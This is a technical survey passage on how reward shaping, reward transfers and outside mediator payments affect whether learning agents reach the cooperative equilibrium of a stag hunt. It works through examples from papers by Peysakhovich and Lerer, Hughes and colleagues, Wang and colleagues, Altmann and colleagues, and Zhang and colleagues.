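Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the comparison with policy-gradient learners. They set h = 2 and m = c = 1, varied g, and gave neither agent, one agent or both a weight of 0.5. They started the agents from random policies and averaged the agents' behaviour at the end of training over many runs. Both the penalty for hunting alone and the prosocial weight affected how often the pairs cooperated. Pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two, but neither kind of pair always cooperated.

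The lack of a guarantee for c = m follows from the threshold. It is harder to explain why making one agent prosocial has nearly the same effect as making both prosocial, because the belief model predicts this only when the prosocial agent is the slower learner. The theorem does not explain it either, since it gives the direction in which the basin changes but not the size of the change. A designer who controls one agent should therefore assume that the experimental result depends on the learning rule. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's later tests with more players and longer games, the value of a single prosocial agent also varied.

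They argue that a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward can still benefit from making that agent prosocial, because the agent earns 2 instead of 1 once the pair cooperates. But the agent can lose a lot of reward before then. Suppose a completely selfless agent has a selfish partner whose belief starts at 0.5 and again moves a tenth of the way each round. The partner forages for 14 rounds before its belief passes 0.875. Over those rounds, the selfless agent earns 98 less than it would have by foraging, and the pair must then hunt together for 98 rounds to make up the difference.

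If the partner never adapts, the selfless agent never recovers the loss. An agent with α = 0.5 would stop hunting once its belief fell below 0.4375. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend selfish play against a partner that does not adapt enough, and warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in games other than stag hunts. They add that when an agent has little influence on what others earn, counting their rewards mostly adds noise and can slow learning.

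Agents that value their partner's reward still need confidence in what the partner will do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player adds a weighted share of the other's payoff to its own but does not know the other's weight. If the loss from cooperating alone exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator, full cooperation and no cooperation can both be equilibria, even with identical payoffs and correct beliefs about how altruistic people are in general. Hashidate also finds that players who doubt their estimates may stop cooperating even when those estimates favour it.

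### Disliking unequal rewards

An agent can also care about how its reward compares with its partner's. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of this in 1999, called inequity aversion, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted for learning agents. With two players, the agent's objective is

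U_i = R_i − λ·max(R_j − R_i, 0) − μ·max(R_i − R_j, 0).

The weight λ sets the agent's penalty for earning less than its partner, and μ sets its penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these penalties to envy and guilt.

In the stag hunt, rewards differ only when one agent hunts alone, and the difference is then c − g. The lone hunter is behind, so it values the outcome at g − λ(c − g). The forager is ahead and gets c − μ(c − g). Hunting is therefore at least as good as foraging when

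p·[h − c + μ(c − g)] ≥ (1 − p)·[m − g + λ(c − g)],

which gives the threshold

p* = [m − g + λ(c − g)] / [h + m − g − c + (λ + μ)(c − g)].

In the running example this is (7 + 7λ)/(8 + 7λ + 7μ). The effect depends on which kind of inequality the agent dislikes:

| Agent | p* |
|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.875 |
| Dislikes being behind (λ = 0.5) | 0.913 |
| Dislikes being ahead (μ = 0.5) | 0.609 |
| Dislikes both (λ = μ = 0.5) | 0.700 |
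| Prosocial (α = 0.5) | 0.438 |

An agent that dislikes being behind has another reason to avoid hunting alone, so it needs to be more confident that its partner will hunt. Disliking being ahead makes an agent less tempted to forage while its partner hunts. But no value of μ removes the safe equilibrium, because an agent that hunts while its partner forages is never ahead and still takes the full loss of 7.

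Prosocial agents fit the same formula with μ = α and λ = −α. They dislike being ahead, but when they are behind they place some value on their partner's higher reward. Because of this second effect, prosociality lowers p* further than a dislike of being ahead alone does at the same weight. In the running example, lowering p* to one half with μ alone requires μ = 6/7, twice the prosocial weight needed.

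When both penalties are present, they raise the threshold in the running example only if λ is more than seven times μ. Fehr and Schmidt expected most people to mind being behind more than being ahead, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Hughes and colleagues got the strongest results in their experiments with λ = 5 and μ = 0.05. In the running example, an agent with both of those weights would need to be 97% sure that its partner will hunt stag before hunting stag itself.

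Those experiments used different games, in which disliking earning less than others can help. Groups of five agents collected apples worth a reward of 1 each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Any agent could fine another, which took 1 from its own reward and 50 from its target's. Because agents earn rewards at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually lose weight, and let every agent observe everyone's total.

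Disliking being ahead worked best in Cleanup. When all five agents had this preference, two of them regularly cleaned the river, and the group earned much more than selfish agents did. Disliking being behind had no such benefit there, but it worked well in Harvest, even when only one agent had the preference. That agent fined the others for picking too much. The apples lasted longer, but the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

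The two-action stag hunt has no fines, so an agent can only be sure of never falling behind if it forages. Hughes and colleagues classify the stag hunt as a game where players fail to cooperate because they fear being left alone, and where they have no temptation to exploit a cooperator. A preference that works through punishment therefore does not help unless the designer also adds a way to punish. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation (2026)* combines caring about others' rewards with a preference for fairness, and reports that this promotes mutual cooperation when agents have to contribute to a shared good.

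Data from people also weakly favour caring about total reward over caring about equality. In *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, 2019), 436 people played a single stag hunt online. Hunting together paid 40 cents, foraging paid 25 and hunting alone paid 5, which puts p* at 0.57. Each person then chose between giving everyone in a group of three 13 cents and giving one of the others 23 cents while the remaining two still got 13.

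When the instructions called the equal split "fair", 73% of people who chose the larger total had hunted, compared with 59% of those who chose equality. When the instructions called the larger total "generous", the figures were 61% and 63%. Capraro and colleagues suggest that people who chose the larger total even when the instructions called it "unfair" preferred it particularly strongly. The difference appeared under only one of the two descriptions, and the study did not change anyone's preferences, so it cannot show that caring more about the total would make a person hunt.

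### How much weight a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, propose a way to measure how much the players of a game must care about one another. They give each player its own payoff plus k times the sum of everyone's payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest k at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, an agent's own reward then counts 1 + k times and its partner's counts k times, so the corresponding prosocial weight is

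α = k / (1 + 2k).

In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, defecting from mutual cooperation raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the total payoff by 1. The selfishness level is the ratio of that gain to that loss, which is 1, and the corresponding prosocial weight is 1/3.

The selfishness level of the stag hunt is zero. Hunting together gives the highest total reward and is already an equilibrium, so the players need no concern for each other to stay there. The measure depends only on whether some equilibrium is optimal, so it doesn't account for learners usually ending up in a different one.

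Apt and Schäfer also consider a stricter variant, the smallest k at which every equilibrium has the highest total. In the running example this k is infinite, because the safe equilibrium remains an equilibrium for every k. Each of two foragers values it at 1 + 2k, and switching to hunting alone would give −6 − 5k, which is always lower. Increasing k can only bring the prosocial weight closer to one half, where p* is still 0.4375.

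The variant is also infinite for a simple coordination game in which both players get 1 if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B remains an equilibrium for every k, because neither player can improve the result alone. Apt and Schäfer consider the variant unpromising because it is so often infinite. A designer facing a stag hunt can still learn from an infinite value that no amount of shared interest, up to a full team reward, will rule out the safe equilibrium.

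Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. They argue that an optimal equilibrium is not enough, since players may choose something else if they doubt that the others will cooperate. They have each player keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s that meets their requirement. For two players, s is 1 − α, so the level of 2/3 in their stag hunt corresponds to the prosocial weight of 1/3 calculated above.

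This measure comes closer to what the designer needs, but Willis and colleagues apply it only to games where switching to cooperation always raises the total reward. The running example is not such a game, because hunting beside a forager lowers the total. Applying their requirement anyway would leave each agent with none of its own reward.

In longer games the designer has to estimate the level by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, first trained groups of seven selfish agents on games similar to Harvest and Cleanup. They then made the agents share more and more of their rewards, until the group's total reward was statistically indistinguishable from the best they had measured. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because sharing has to change behaviour the agents have already learned.

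In the harvesting game, the average total rose from 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward to 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent values an apple it picks two and a half times as much as one picked by another agent. In the cleaning game, agents could keep between 25% and 29%. The groups could therefore cooperate without full team reward, which would leave each agent with only 14%.

Sharing more reward than necessary did not help: when Willis and colleagues trained new groups from agents that had never met others, the estimated levels produced better results than a team reward in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily which of their actions lead to reward when they keep more of their own. Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, and the researchers warn that such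 groups might still settle on a selfish equilibrium.

A designer could also fit the weight to human behaviour. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt (2026)* penalises an agent for its partner's shortfall in a game where the two take turns choosing between a safe option and a lottery. The weight fitted to human data is 1.118, more than twice the uncalibrated comparison value of 0.5. But a weight that reproduces human behaviour might not lead agents to cooperate in a stag hunt, since people in van Huyck and colleagues' larger groups also ended up at the worst equilibrium.

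## Letting agents transfer rewards to each other

A prosocial weight changes what the agents value. The designer can instead leave them selfish and let them transfer rewards to each other. In the stag hunt, a transfer gives the receiver a reason to hunt only if the receiver gets a larger transfer for hunting than for foraging. Plain gifts do not meet this condition, but agents that can give them still end up hunting more often in risky games.

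### Gifts and who pays for them

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave learning agents an extra action that passes reward to others. They tested this action with ten deep Q-learners in a version of Harvest, an apple-picking game in which greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, or send a gift worth 1, which the agents within range shared equally. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost what it gave. Under two other rules, the giver lost nothing but could give only a limited amount, either 40 per episode or 1 for every two apples it picked.

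Agents that couldn't give rewards, and agents that gave without losing any of their own, all overpicked for a long period, from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. Agents that gave from their own reward dipped only briefly and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, almost 2,000 episodes before the others. By the end of training, hardly any agent was still giving.

All three rules let agents receive gifts, but only the one that reduced the giver's reward helped. Lupu and Precup attribute much of the benefit to exploration. Early in training the agents act at random, so they often give by accident and lose reward if anyone is in range. They can avoid this loss by using the beam to remove whoever is in front of them, so they learn to aim it early. Later they need the same skill to keep the number of pickers low enough for the apples to grow back.

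Lupu and Precup also think that gifts encouraged restraint. When they disabled both beams and tested the trained agents again, those whose gifts had come out of their own reward had become greedy more slowly than the rest, but every group eventually picked the orchard bare.

### Zero-sum gifts in the stag hunt

Wang and colleagues brought zero-sum gifting to the stag hunt. Each agent chooses Hunt or Forage and, at the same time, whether to give. If agent i gives b_i, its payoff in a game with N players is

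R_i − b_i + (sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1),

where R_i is its reward from the original game. The gifts cancel out across the group, so the total reward stays the same.

In a game played once, giving is strictly dominated, meaning that another choice is better whatever the others do. If an agent takes the same action without its gift of b_i, it gets the same reward from the game and receives the same gifts, but it keeps b_i. No agent therefore gives anything in equilibrium. Without gifts, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the pure equilibria are also the same.

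Wang and colleagues then trained deep Q-learners with and without the option to give 10. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with everyone hunting. In the games with three and four players, each agent plays the medium-risk stag hunt with all the others and receives the average reward. In the repeated game, two agents play ten rounds and see each other's last action.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
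|---|---|---|
| High risk (g = −10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk (g = −6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk (g = −2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Repeated game | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts help most in games where agents otherwise never hunt together, but even with gifts, at least 78% of runs fail in each of these games. The drop at low risk is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder.

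### Why the gift itself doesn't make hunting safer

Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that a gift reduces the receiver's risk and so encourages it to hunt. To check this in the running example, suppose the partner hunts with probability p and gives 10 with probability q. The agent's expected reward is 8p − 6 + 10q if it hunts and 1 + 10q if it forages. The difference is 8p − 7, the same as without gifts. A lone hunter whose partner gives the gift gets 4 instead of −6, but it would have got 11 by foraging. The hunting threshold stays at 7/8 because the gift doesn't depend on what the receiver does.

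The effect must therefore come from the learning process. Wang and colleagues also studied an idealised version of it, in which each agent adjusts the probabilities of its four actions in the direction that raises its own expected reward. Gifts also enlarged the cooperative basin in this model. But the gifts an agent receives depend only on its partner's probabilities, so they don't affect how it adjusts its own. The whole effect in this model comes from the reward the giver loses, and both agents would learn in exactly the same way if the 10 disappeared instead of reaching the partner.

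An example shows how a cost can lead agents to hunt. Suppose both agents start with these probabilities:

| | Without a gift | With a gift |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 45% | 5% |
| **Forage** | 5% | 45% |

At first, each agent hunts half the time in total, so without the option to give, the pair would end up foraging. But giving lowers an agent's own reward by 10, so both agents quickly learn to stop. Because they mostly gave while foraging, they also stop most of their foraging. Working through the learning rule step by step shows that each agent's total probability of hunting passes 7/8 while both still sometimes give. From then on, hunting is the better reply, and the pair settles on it.

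If the agents had started out giving mostly when they hunted, they would have unlearned hunting and ended up foraging, as they would have without gifts. This is why random starting habits can help on balance. When hunting alone carries a heavy penalty, almost every pair is already heading for the safe equilibrium, so there is little cooperation for gifts to disrupt. When the penalty is small, more pairs would have hunted without gifts, and gifts may lead some of them to stop.

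This account fits the deep Q-learning results quite well. Without gifts, success falls from 25.4% to zero as the penalty for hunting alone grows, but with gifts it stays between 19% and 22%. Wang and colleagues also found that riskier games need larger gifts. The account predicts this, since the agents have to stop giving before they learn to stop hunting because of their losses from hunting alone.

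Deep Q-learners could also be affected by the gifts they receive, because they learn from samples. If a gift arrives when an agent is hunting alone, the agent records a reward of 4 for hunting instead of −6, and may need many more rounds to correct its estimate. Chance gifts can just as easily favour foraging. A control in which the giver loses the reward but nobody receives it would show how much this matters, but Wang and colleagues compared only games with and without gifts.

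In the repeated game, an agent can also choose to give only when its partner hunted in the previous round, which makes the gift a reward for hunting. Wang and colleagues point out that this can create new equilibria, and they call their results for the repeated game preliminary.

### Exchanging a fixed share

Agents could also agree before the game to share their rewards. In Willis and colleagues' reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and the others split the rest. Because the agents actually transfer rewards, they need a binding agreement, such as a legal contract or a program that makes the transfers automatically.

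Unlike a prosocial weight, a one-way transfer changes the receiver's incentives. Suppose one agent in the running example gives the other a quarter of its reward and gets nothing in return. The giver's threshold stays at 0.875, because all its payoffs shrink in proportion. The receiver now loses more by foraging beside a hunter, so its threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.70. If both hunt, the giver keeps 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would get from foraging without the transfer. If both forage, it keeps only 0.75.

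Willis and colleagues' self-interest level, the largest s that makes cooperation everyone's best choice, applies only to social dilemmas, which they define by three conditions:

1. The total reward rises whenever an agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others are doing.
2. An agent sometimes does better for itself by defecting.
3. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

These conditions guarantee that some level exists. If every agent keeps only 1/n of its reward, each receives the average reward, and by the first condition each agent raises that average by cooperating.

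The running example meets the last two conditions but not the first, because hunting beside a forager lowers the total reward. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply. The safe equilibrium remains under an equal split, just as it does with a prosocial weight of 0.5. An unequal contract wouldn't remove it either, because no share of the forager's fixed reward can make up for a lone hunter's loss.

Willis and colleagues use a stag hunt that does meet all three conditions, because a lone hunter there helps its partner more than it hurts itself. In that game, unequal contracts can let agents keep much more of their rewards. Suppose ten agents stand in a ring, and each one's reward depends on its own action and that of the next agent. Under equal exchange, they can keep at most 2/11 of their rewards, or 18%, because most of what they give goes to agents that have no influence on them. If each agent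 gives only to the agent whose action affects its reward, they can keep two thirds.

The condition on total reward can also fail in longer games where it seems to hold. Willis and colleagues tested reward exchange in Externality Mushrooms, where five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that also reward the rest of the group. Exchange didn't help, and performance fell slightly as agents shared more. They then compared groups with different numbers of cooperators and found that total reward was highest when one agent defected.

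The agents' difficulty in that game resembles the one in the stag hunt. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating the kind that rewards everyone. Agents that trained together from the start almost never discovered this, because the benefit arrives many steps later. Agents did discover it when they began alone and met the other players one at a time, whereas sharing rewards did not help.

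### Paying for particular actions

A transfer that depends on the receiver's action can change the receiver's best reply. If the partner transfers b to an agent for hunting, the agent's gain from hunting over foraging becomes 8p − 7 + b. The threshold for p falls to (7 − b)/8 and reaches zero at b = 7, so any transfer above 7 removes the safe equilibrium.

Making this transfer isn't always in the partner's interest. A partner that is hunting gains 8 when the agent hunts too, so it would still benefit after transferring 7, but a partner that is foraging gains nothing from the agent's switch to hunting.

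*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIO, a method in which agents learn which of each other's actions to reward. Each agent has an incentive function that takes its own observation and the other agents' actions and produces a reward for each of those agents. To train this function, the giver works out how the reward will change the recipient's policy at the recipient's next update, and how that change will affect the giver's own reward from the game. It then adjusts the function to increase its own reward from the game. The basic method assumes that the giver knows the other agents' parameters and how they learn, though Yang and colleagues later replace this knowledge with a model of those agents.

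In the stag hunt, this method would get only a weak learning signal near the safe equilibrium. A giver that hunts stag a tenth of the time gains only 0.8 per round on average if its partner switches to hunting stag. The giver has a much stronger reason to transfer reward once it hunts stag regularly, but by then the pair is already closer to cooperating.

### When the size of the rewards changes

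An incentive that works at the start of training may become too small if the game's rewards grow. Multiplying every reward in the running example by 5 leaves p* at 7/8, because the threshold depends only on the ratios between payoff differences. But the loss from hunting alone rises from 7 to 35. A payment of 7, which used to make hunting worthwhile at any p, now lowers the threshold only to 0.70.

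Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose a method called DRIVE that adjusts payments to the size of the rewards. After each round, two agents do the following:

1. An agent whose outcome was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to the other as a request.
2. The other agent subtracts that number from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.
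3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the other subtracts it.

In larger groups, an agent uses the lowest of the differences it receives, so the neighbour that is doing worst determines the penalty.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation yields −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Suppose one agent always defects and the other always cooperates. The defector sends 0, and the cooperator, whose average is −3, sends back −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so their payoffs have swapped. Cooperating is now better whatever the other does. If all rewards double, so does the difference, and if the same amount is added to all of them, it cancels out. (The extended abstract by Altmann and colleagues describes the same swap but prints a formula with the signs reversed, which would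 give the defector 3.)

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in two games where agents collect coins, and in Harvest with twelve agents. They compared it with methods including LIO and MATE, which has agents exchange tokens of a fixed size. They ran each method 20 times, each for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. With stable rewards, agents using DRIVE or MATE cooperated most in the coin games and Harvest.

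They then changed the rewards during training. In one schedule the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. In a third they rose in steps, starting at ten times the original size, and in a fourth they rose and fell.

DRIVE kept cooperating under all four schedules, though its cooperation dipped briefly in the fourth when rewards were close to zero. MATE kept cooperating only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and in some other cases it did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO kept cooperating in the four-player coin game but cooperated much less in the other games.

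### DRIVE in the stag hunt

All of these games have the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, so the results don't show what DRIVE would do in a stag hunt. In the running example, the swap would give a lone hunter 1 and the forager beside it −6, which are the payoffs of completely selfless agents, with a prosocial weight of 1. An agent whose partner hunts then gets 2 for hunting and −6 for foraging. An agent whose partner forages gets 1 either way, so both foraging is still technically an equilibrium. Hunting would be strictly better whatever the partner does only in stag hunts where c is greater than m.

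Even this result depends on the agents repeating the same actions. The compensation is based on the hunter's average reward, so an agent that tries hunting once beside a forager doesn't get its 7 back immediately. Instead, its average falls and it receives slightly more in each round from then until the episode ends, whatever it does next. If the average covers one episode of 150 rounds and the forager always sends a request, a hunt at a random point in the episode brings in 7 in total. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Altmann and colleagues use in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that compensation is worth only about 2.4, so a lone hunter still loses about 4.6 on average. DRIVE might therefore do much less to move agents out of the safe equilibrium than the swapped payoffs suggest.

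DRIVE also needs the agents to follow the protocol. A defector that sends no request avoids the penalty and keeps its full reward. Altmann and colleagues argue that such a defector gives up the benefits of later exchanges, but in their two-player example it gets the highest payoff in the game by not sending a request. In a larger group, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector sends a request. A designer who controls all the agents can make them follow the protocol, but selfish agents that choose whether to report their rewards have a reason not to.

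## Paying agents from outside to reach the cooperative equilibrium

A mediator is an outside party that observes what the agents do and pays them. It doesn't need the agents to report their own rewards, which was DRIVE's weak point, and it doesn't have to take from one agent to pay another. In the stag hunt, a mediator can make hunting stag the better choice by paying agents, and it no longer has to pay once both hunt stag.

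### A bonus for hunting or insurance against hunting alone

The simplest scheme pays an agent a bonus b every time it hunts. In the running example, this lowers the hunting threshold p* to (7 − b)/8, just as a transfer of b from the partner does.

The mediator could instead insure the agents, paying k only to an agent that hunts while its partner forages. This changes the payoff for hunting alone from −6 to −6 + k and leaves the other three payoffs as they were. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is now at least as good as foraging when 2p + (1 − p)(k − 6) ≥ 1, which gives

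p* = (7 − k)/(8 − k).

| Size of payment | p* with a bonus | p* with insurance | Cost per round once both hunt: bonus | Cost per round once both hunt: insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 12 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

A bonus of 3 and insurance of 6 each lower p* to one half. In the belief model from the first section, the two agents would then end up hunting from half of all starting points instead of 1.8%.

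The two schemes also cost the same at first if the agents begin by choosing at random. Each agent then hunts half the time and hunts alone a quarter of the time, so the bonus and the insurance each cost 1.5 per agent per round. As the agents learn to hunt, the cost of the bonus doubles to 3 per agent while the cost of the insurance falls to zero. The mediator would then pay 6 per round in bonuses for an outcome worth only 2 more to the pair than foraging.

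Insurance above 7 removes the safe equilibrium. A lone hunter then gets more than 1, and a hunter whose partner also hunts still gets 2, so hunting is strictly better whatever the partner does.

### Promises that cost nothing at an equilibrium

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) worked out how much an interested party must pay to bring about an outcome in a game. The party can promise the players non-negative payments that depend on what everyone does, but it can't change the rules or forbid any action. It must be able to observe the players' actions, and the players must trust it to pay.

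The party's only assumption about how the players reason is that none of them uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is (weakly) dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The promises are a k-implementation of an outcome if they make each player's part of that outcome its only undominated strategy and the party has to pay at most k in total when the players choose that outcome.

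In one of their examples, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one if it has that provider to itself, and half as much if they share. The party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow one is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. The agents therefore choose different providers, so the party pays nothing.

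The general result gives the price of any outcome z in which nobody randomises:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, x is any strategy available to player i, and z₋ᵢ is what the other players do in z. Each term is the most that a player could gain if it alone deviated from z, or zero if it can't gain anything.

To see why, suppose the party wants player i to choose its part of z. The party should promise payments only for that action, since rewarding any other would be a waste. For each combination of the others' actions, the promised payment must at least equal what the player could gain by choosing another action. If the others don't play their part of z, the promise can be as large as necessary, because the party will never have to keep it. If they do, the party has to pay, so the total price is the sum of the players' gains from leaving z. Promising slightly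 more than necessary at an outcome other than z makes the target action strictly better in at least one case.

The price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, it is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt, and promising 7 to a lone hunter is enough to make hunting weakly dominant. Getting one agent to hunt while the other forages would cost 8 every round, because the hunter could gain 7 by switching and the forager could gain 1.

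A mediator could also move the agents to the worse equilibrium, where both forage, without ending up paying anything. Promising 1 to an agent that forages alone makes foraging weakly dominant, and this promise is much smaller than the one needed to reach the better equilibrium.

### Why the promise fails in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma that Babes and colleagues used, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. If the game is played once, each player can gain 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so the price of mutual cooperation is 2, or 1 per player.

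Insurance can't avoid this cost. Promising to pay a lone cooperator makes cooperation more attractive when the other player defects, but when the other player cooperates, a player still gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Only a payment for mutual cooperation can change that, and the outside party has to make this payment whenever both players cooperate. If the game is repeated between players that treat each round separately, the party has to pay again every round.

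A fine would solve the problem, because the mediator could charge a lone defector more than 1 and would collect nothing once both players cooperate. *K-Implementation* rules out fines by requiring non-negative payments. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) lets the designer make an action worse as well as better. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the designer changes the losses only when exactly one player betrays the other, reducing the loss of the player who stayed silent and increasing the betrayer's.

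In simulations of 10,000 rounds, both players stayed silent 85% of the time, and the changes cost the designer an average of 0.71 per round. With ten million rounds, these figures were 99% and 0.03. A designer that can impose fines can therefore sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at an average cost that approaches zero. Payments alone can't achieve this in the prisoner's dilemma, but they are enough in the stag hunt.

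### Steering learners that start out ignoring the promise

Players who understand a promise of payment can respond to it without being paid. But an agent that learns only from its own rewards has to hunt alone at least a few times to discover that it is insured, so the mediator will have to pay something. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023, revised 2026) ask how much the mediator must pay.

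In their steering problem, the same players play a game for T rounds, and the mediator has a target equilibrium in mind. Before each round, the mediator chooses how much it will pay each player for each possible outcome, between zero and a maximum P. The players choose their strategies and receive their payoffs from the game plus the payments. The mediator succeeds if two quantities go to zero as T grows:

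1. The average payment that each player actually receives.
2. The distance between how often each outcome occurs and how often it would occur at the target equilibrium, added up over all outcomes.

The first condition allows the total payment to grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A designer who trains the agents spends no money on these payments, which are only numbers added to the reward. The condition still matters because it makes the average payment per round shrink toward zero, so the agents end up learning from almost the original reward.

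Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players are no-regret learners. A player's regret is the difference between what it would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight and what it did earn, counting the payments in both. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Many standard learning rules have this property, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its accumulated reward grows. Deep Q-learners like those Wang and colleagues trained are not guaranteed to have it.

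Having no regret doesn't lead agents to cooperate. Two agents that always forage in the stag hunt have no regret, because foraging is the best reply to a partner that always forages. Assuming that agents have no regret does rule out some ways of exploiting a mediator. If the insurance is above 9, for instance, two agents that take turns hunting alone earn more than if they always hunt together. But each would earn even more by hunting in every round while the other kept alternating, so both accumulate regret.

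### The payment rule and why it works

For games in which everyone chooses once and the mediator sees every choice, Zhang and colleagues combine the two payments described above. They first scale the game's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Each player that plays its part of the target equilibrium receives a small bonus α if everyone else does too, and 1 + α if somebody doesn't. A player that does anything else receives no payment.

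In the stag hunt, this means a hunter gets the bonus α in every round, plus insurance of 1 if its partner forages. The proof that this works has four steps. They are described here for hunting, but they hold for any equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

1. Hunting is always better than foraging by at least α. If the others all hunt, hunting is already at least as good because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus adds α. If somebody forages, an agent can lose at most 1 by hunting, since all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it receives 1 + α.
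2. Each time an agent forages, it therefore adds at least α to its regret. If R(T) is the bound on regret over T rounds, an agent can forage in at most a share 4R(T)/(αT) of them. The factor of 4 allows for the wider range of rewards once the mediator adds its payments.
3. With n agents, somebody forages in at most a share ε/α of rounds, where ε = 4nR(T)/T. Each such round counts twice towards the distance from the target, once because the target outcome is missing and once because another outcome has occurred. The distance is therefore at most 2ε/α.
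4. An agent receives at most α per round as a bonus, plus 1 in rounds where another agent forages, so its average payment is at most α + ε/α.

A large bonus makes the agents learn faster but costs more in every round. Setting α = √ε balances the two and bounds both the average payment and the distance by 2√ε.

With two agents and R(T) = √T, ε after a million rounds is 4 × 2 × 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.008, and both bounds are about 0.18. The distance counts each missed round twice, so the agents hunt together in at least 91% of rounds. Halving the bounds takes sixteen times as many rounds, because they shrink with the fourth root of T.

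This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Payoffs in the running example range from −6 to 2, so one unit of scaled payoff is worth 8 points. An average payment of 0.18 is about 1.4 points per agent, more than the 1 point each agent gains from cooperation. The bound on the payment doesn't fall below 1 point until about 4.2 million rounds.

The bound can be improved for the stag hunt. The method has to work for any equilibrium, including those that a player could leave without losing anything, but an agent that leaves mutual hunting loses 1 point, or 1/8 on the scaled version. The mediator can therefore drop the bonus and keep only the insurance, which is worth 8 points. Hunting is then exactly 1 point better whatever the partner does.

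Under the same regret assumption, an agent's total regret after a million rounds, including payments, is at most 2 × 1,000. Each round in which it forages adds 1/8 to this regret, so it can forage in at most 16,000 rounds, or 1.6% of them. Both agents therefore hunt in at least 96.8% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.13 points per agent. This bound is proportional to 1/√T, so it is ten times smaller with a hundred times as many rounds.

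### Why no fixed budget is enough for every learner

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget, however large, is enough for a mediator to steer every no-regret learner, even though the insurance eventually stops paying out.

In a two-player game with a good equilibrium and a worse one, a pair of learners can exhaust the mediator's budget. The learners see the payments on offer in each round before they act. If the worse equilibrium is still an equilibrium under these payments, the learners play it and have no regret in that round. To disrupt it, the mediator has to offer a payment of more than 1/2 for some other outcome, and the learners then play that outcome and collect the payment.

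A budget of B allows this at most 2B times. Those rounds may add to the learners' regret, so the learners first spend B² rounds playing any equilibrium of the game with payments. By then, their permitted regret of 2√T is large enough to cover all the rounds in which they collect money. With a budget of 100, they play the worse equilibrium in all but 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts.

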